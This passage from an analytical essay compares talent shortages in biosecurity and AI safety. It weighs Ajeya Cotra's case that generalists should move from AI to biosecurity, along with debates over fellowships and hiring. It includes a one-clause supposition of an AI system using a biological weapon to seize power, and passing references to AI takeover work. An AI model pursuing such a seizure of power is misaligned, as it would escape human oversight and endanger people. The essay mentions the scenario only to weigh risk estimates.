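The field may have caused part of its own shortage. A reader replied that there were few good routes into work on worst-case biology, largely because people feared that discussing the threats would give attackers ideas. The writer agreed that this fear had held back recruitment, and that the field's limited success in developing talent and publicising itself was probably the biggest reason people chose AI over biology. Bakerlee also believes that he and others have been too cautious about discussing the threats. Years of avoiding publicity may help explain why the field has few experienced leaders now.

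A 2026 essay makes the broadest appeal, calling for "agentic" people of any background, meaning people who start things without waiting for permission. Its author works with student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, but wrote in a personal capacity. The author thinks a shortage of people is the field's main constraint, and particularly wants founders, operations staff, former government employees and logistics specialists.

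The same author acknowledges that the field is mostly geared to people who are mid-career or later. The author mainly advises students to bring in others by running events, starting campus groups and persuading older professionals to change career. This work could be useful, but little of it is paid. The author has also helped to launch several mentored research programmes and says that mentors are the hardest thing to find, so attracting more students could mean a longer wait for a mentor.

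These three accounts of a shortage are not independent. Bakerlee works for the field's main funder, the other two writers were promoting the field, and the essay relies on Bakerlee's head count. He is a good source on whether money is available, because his employer provides it. His claim that leaders are scarce is harder to check, since the qualities he wants don't appear on a CV and his team has to judge who has them. A funder could truthfully say it lacked leaders even if it had rejected 95 out of 100 people who wanted the role. It would help to know how many people have offered to run these projects and why his team turned any of them down.

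Employers' behaviour gives the claim some support. Barnow and colleagues point out that employers in a real shortage search more widely. Coefficient Giving has begun working with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, on grants for people who want to change career, and BlueDot is trying out a fellowship meant to find entrepreneurs.

### Cotra's case for moving from AI to biosecurity

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Snyder-Beattie, made the most direct comparison between the fields in an October 2025 online post, *Ajeya's Quick takes*. Cotra bet that a number of generalists (people who are good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done) should probably move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity.

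Cotra thought AI was much more dangerous than biology, putting the risk of existential catastrophe at 20–30 per cent from AI and 1–3 per cent from biology. But far fewer people were working on biological risk, and the field had plenty of straightforward projects that could "take a big bite out of the problem". Such projects were harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. Cotra suggested that people apply to help Snyder-Beattie's team start and expand organisations that detect pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and develop sterilisation technology.

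Cotra wrote that the move should appeal most to people who find it hard to tell whether their AI work does any good, people with a background in engineering or the hard sciences, and people who prefer solving technical problems to communications and politics but are not suited to machine-learning research. Cotra also warned that biology was "not my lane" and that the estimate of its risk came partly from others.

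By these figures, the risk from AI is about 7 to 30 times the biological risk. The midpoints of the two ranges, 25 and 2 per cent, give a ratio of 12.5. At that ratio, a generalist should move to work on biological risk only if the fraction of it they would remove is at least 12.5 times the fraction of AI risk they would otherwise remove.

The difference in field size could account for much of that. If each doubling of a field removes the same fraction of its risk, as assumed earlier, one more person removes about seven times as large a fraction in a field of 160 people as in a field of 1,100. At those sizes, biology would also have to be about 1.8 times as tractable for the move to be worthwhile. If AI safety has 3,000 people, the size difference alone gives a factor of nearly 19, which is more than enough. Cotra's numbers therefore make the conclusion plausible, but it depends on an uncertain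 head count and on how useful a particular generalist would be in each field.

The commenter elifland asked whether the 1–3 per cent included biological disasters that AI helped to cause, and whether it allowed for how soon AI might become far more capable than people. Cotra believed that the figure included people using AI to make more dangerous weapons, and that it allowed for those timelines. It probably left out an AI system using a biological weapon to seize power. Defences against pandemics would also help in that case, so the comparison was slightly unfair to biology.

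The same commenter also objected that comparing catastrophic risks leaves out much of what is at stake with AI. Someone could work on AI to make a good future better, to prevent extreme suffering, or to stop a small group from using AI to take power. AI might also soon determine how everything else turns out. Cotra accepted that anyone who cares about these things and is suited to working on them has a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But most generalists in the field were working on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, and Cotra thought it fair to compare that work directly with biology.

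David Thorstad, a philosopher, saw little evidence that biology poses any existential risk. He said that people would hardly ever tell him what they were worried about, and that when they did, he found it implausible. Snyder-Beattie replied that mirror life would be an existential risk if the world were unprepared for it.

This answers Thorstad's request for an example, but doesn't show the risk is as high as 1 per cent. If it were 0.1 per cent, AI would be 250 times as dangerous on Cotra's middle estimate, and even the larger head count for AI safety would fall far short of justifying the move.

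Cotra's argument is about a small set of neglected projects and is addressed to people who already work on AI. It does not rely on the shortage of public health workers. A materials scientist who can improve a respirator would suit these projects better than someone who could fill one of the 80,000 missing health posts.

### Research training and other gaps in AI safety

A common complaint in AI safety is that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. A newcomer argued this in a 2025 online essay, drawing on about 30 hours of research and on conversations with leaders of AI safety organisations. The newcomer had finished a selective pre-university fellowship, then spent six months applying for others without success. They had an obvious personal interest in the subject and were looking for collaborators to work on it.

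The essay counts more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, only three of them for people who do not plan to be researchers. Yet the leaders broadly agreed that recruiting for roles other than research was more important at the time. They disagreed about whether policy specialists, public advocates, founders or managers were needed most. The essay also cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism who gave high priority to leadership, policy expertise and media skills, though that movement covers more than AI safety.

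According to the newcomer, this mismatch shapes who enters the field. Fellowships select people for research ability, and organisations then choose their managers and policy staff from that pool. Someone who is a good researcher but would be an outstanding advocate may never get in. Others see that most advertised routes lead to research and assume there is no other way to contribute.

The essay gives the example of two candidates for a senior management job. One completed MATS, became a researcher and was later promoted to manage other researchers. The other has a business degree, has managed people at a technology company for years and has started an AI safety group in their spare time. The newcomer thought employers would unfairly see the first candidate as more committed to the cause.

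An experienced recruiter replied that they would choose the first candidate for a different reason. They could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, and had done so, but could not teach a career manager enough technical knowledge to set good priorities. They also denied that "leadership" and "policy expertise" in the survey were other names for management and communications. The newcomer answered, "You've changed my mind." Another commenter, a former civil servant, agreed with the recruiter and described teaching maths to a group of non-technical people, all of whom dropped out.

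The recruiter's objection weakens the case for bringing in general managers, but it doesn't explain why there were so few programmes for future policy specialists or advocates. There is also little sign that beginners are reluctant to do this work. The three non-research fellowships each accepted 2 per cent of applicants or fewer, a lower rate than MATS. Another reader of the essay had heard that organisations hesitate to take on inexperienced operations staff because their mistakes could do real damage. The shortage that leaders describe therefore seems to be of people who can already do these jobs, while many who would like to learn them cannot find a place.

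### How more money would affect each field

Hardly any of these people say their field lacks beginners. The scholars at the American Academy come closest, but they want both more students and the money to support them.

An extra $1 million a year would pay for four to seven people, at the cost per employee assumed earlier. Nuclear policy organisations could probably fill those posts quickly, because many experienced people have recently lost jobs. In AI safety, the effect would depend on how organisations spent the money. More fellowships would help more beginners enter the field, but would not by themselves provide the experienced managers and policy specialists leaders want. In biosecurity, if Bakerlee is right, much of the money might go unspent until someone capable came forward to lead a project.

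Finding leaders for biosecurity projects could also create jobs for beginners. If all ten of Bakerlee's projects found a leader, and each leader hired five people, the field would gain 60 jobs, including the leaders' own, an increase of more than a third. One experienced manager who moved into biosecurity could improve new graduates' job prospects more than a campaign to interest more graduates in the field.
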